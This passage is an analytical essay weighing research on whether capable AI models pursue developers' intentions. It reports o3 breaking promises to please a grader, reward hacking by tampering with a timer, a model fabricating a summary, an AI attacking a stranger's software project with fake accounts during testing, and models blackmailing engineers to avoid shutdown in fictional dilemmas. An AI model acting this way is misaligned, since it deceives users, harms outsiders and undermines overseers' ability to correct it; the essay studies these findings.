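When the grader rewards what developers want, the two policies behave identically, so a model's good performance doesn't show which one it follows. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted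 honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
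|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In one transcript, the late version noted that leadership regarded broken commitments as a serious failure, called its plan "explicit deception", and went ahead with it.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. The versions differed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

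This is good evidence for the restated form of "it knows but doesn't care", since nobody wrote the preference for the grader into o3. It counts against Jiro's assumption that it will be easy to make a machine pursue our intentions once it understands them. But these versions had no safety training, so they aren't what customers got. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model follows the grader for its own sake or as a means to something else, so they didn't show that o3 had a final goal.

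### Knowing that the result is unwanted

Older examples of reward hacking fit Pinker's picture of a blundering machine. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game by being rewarded for points had no information that people wanted it to finish the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a different kind of case. METR asked the released o3 to write fast code. The model instead found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer so that its code seemed to take almost no time.

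METR then asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. Asking it not to cheat made almost no difference on that task. But on some other tasks, o3 consistently thought its tricks were what the user wanted, so some of its cheating may have been honest misunderstanding. Cheating was rare in METR's larger set of tasks, at 0.7 percent of runs, but far more common where the model could read the whole scoring program.

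Training seems to be part of the cause. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models, each before and after the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length. They used eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, the model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty, and the grader checked only that each summary existed and had the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested separately, read the grading program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

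After training, the four models exploited such flaws 32 to 170 percent more often. On average, the increase was much larger in coding tasks, which resemble their training, than in other tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the models couldn't get far enough to cheat before training. In these settings, telling models not to exploit the flaw reduced the cheating considerably but didn't stop it completely.

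These results are evidence against the prediction that a capable machine will do what we mean because it understands what we mean. They are weaker evidence against Pinker's claim about engineers, since METR caught the cheating and most of it was easy to spot. But METR warned that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### An attack that the model called harmful

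A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger to accept it.

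During the attack, Mythos 5 described its target as simulated. This looks like a factual mistake, which would be closer to Pinker's blundering robot than to Bensinger's indifferent genie. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so the model couldn't reach the real internet. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let one copy continue and asked another what it thought.

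After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm, but after 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. It stopped in most cases only when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in the replay also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

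While working on the task, Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to persuade itself that the target was fake, so it isn't quite right to say that it knew and didn't care. For example, it concluded that the project's owner was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified were in favor of carrying on. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had favored finishing tasks, but they couldn't confirm it without access to the training data.

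This result counts against Loosemore's view, because Mythos 5 behaved much like the machine he thought impossible. It correctly described what was wrong with its plan and followed the plan anyway. He expected that kind of incoherence to spread until the machine was useless, yet Mythos 5 was a very capable hacker. He could fairly reply that it isn't a superintelligence and that nobody knows whether such incoherence would persist in one. The replay gives Jiro some support, since an explicit prohibition worked 22 times out of 25, but three failures would be far too many for a dangerous machine.

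The same investigation is relevant to the claim that testing will catch bad goals. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, whereas Anthropic's later models did so in 1 percent or fewer. The drop may reflect the steady engineering progress that Pinker expects, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion.

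### Training that carried over

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that, in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down, sabotaged research, or framed somebody for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

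They then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. None of these conversations showed an AI facing a temptation of its own, yet 3 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the closely matched examples. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. When they skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

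This helps Jiro and Barnett's case, because the model already understood a good deal about ethics and its developers used that understanding to change what it did in situations they hadn't trained it on. It also fits Loosemore's view that motives are spread across a mass of connected knowledge, so changing how a machine advises people could also change its own behavior. And it counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky and Soares, on which training shapes preferences too indirectly for developers to steer them.

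Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that rewards it. In the example of the 1,000 tasks, lessons in ethics might make a model follow its developers' intentions at first, but the ten faulty tasks would still reward it for ignoring them. By the time of the May 2026 paper, Anthropic had applied the methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 on, and Mythos 5 still attacked a stranger's project that July. It was working on a long, difficult task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over least well to such situations.
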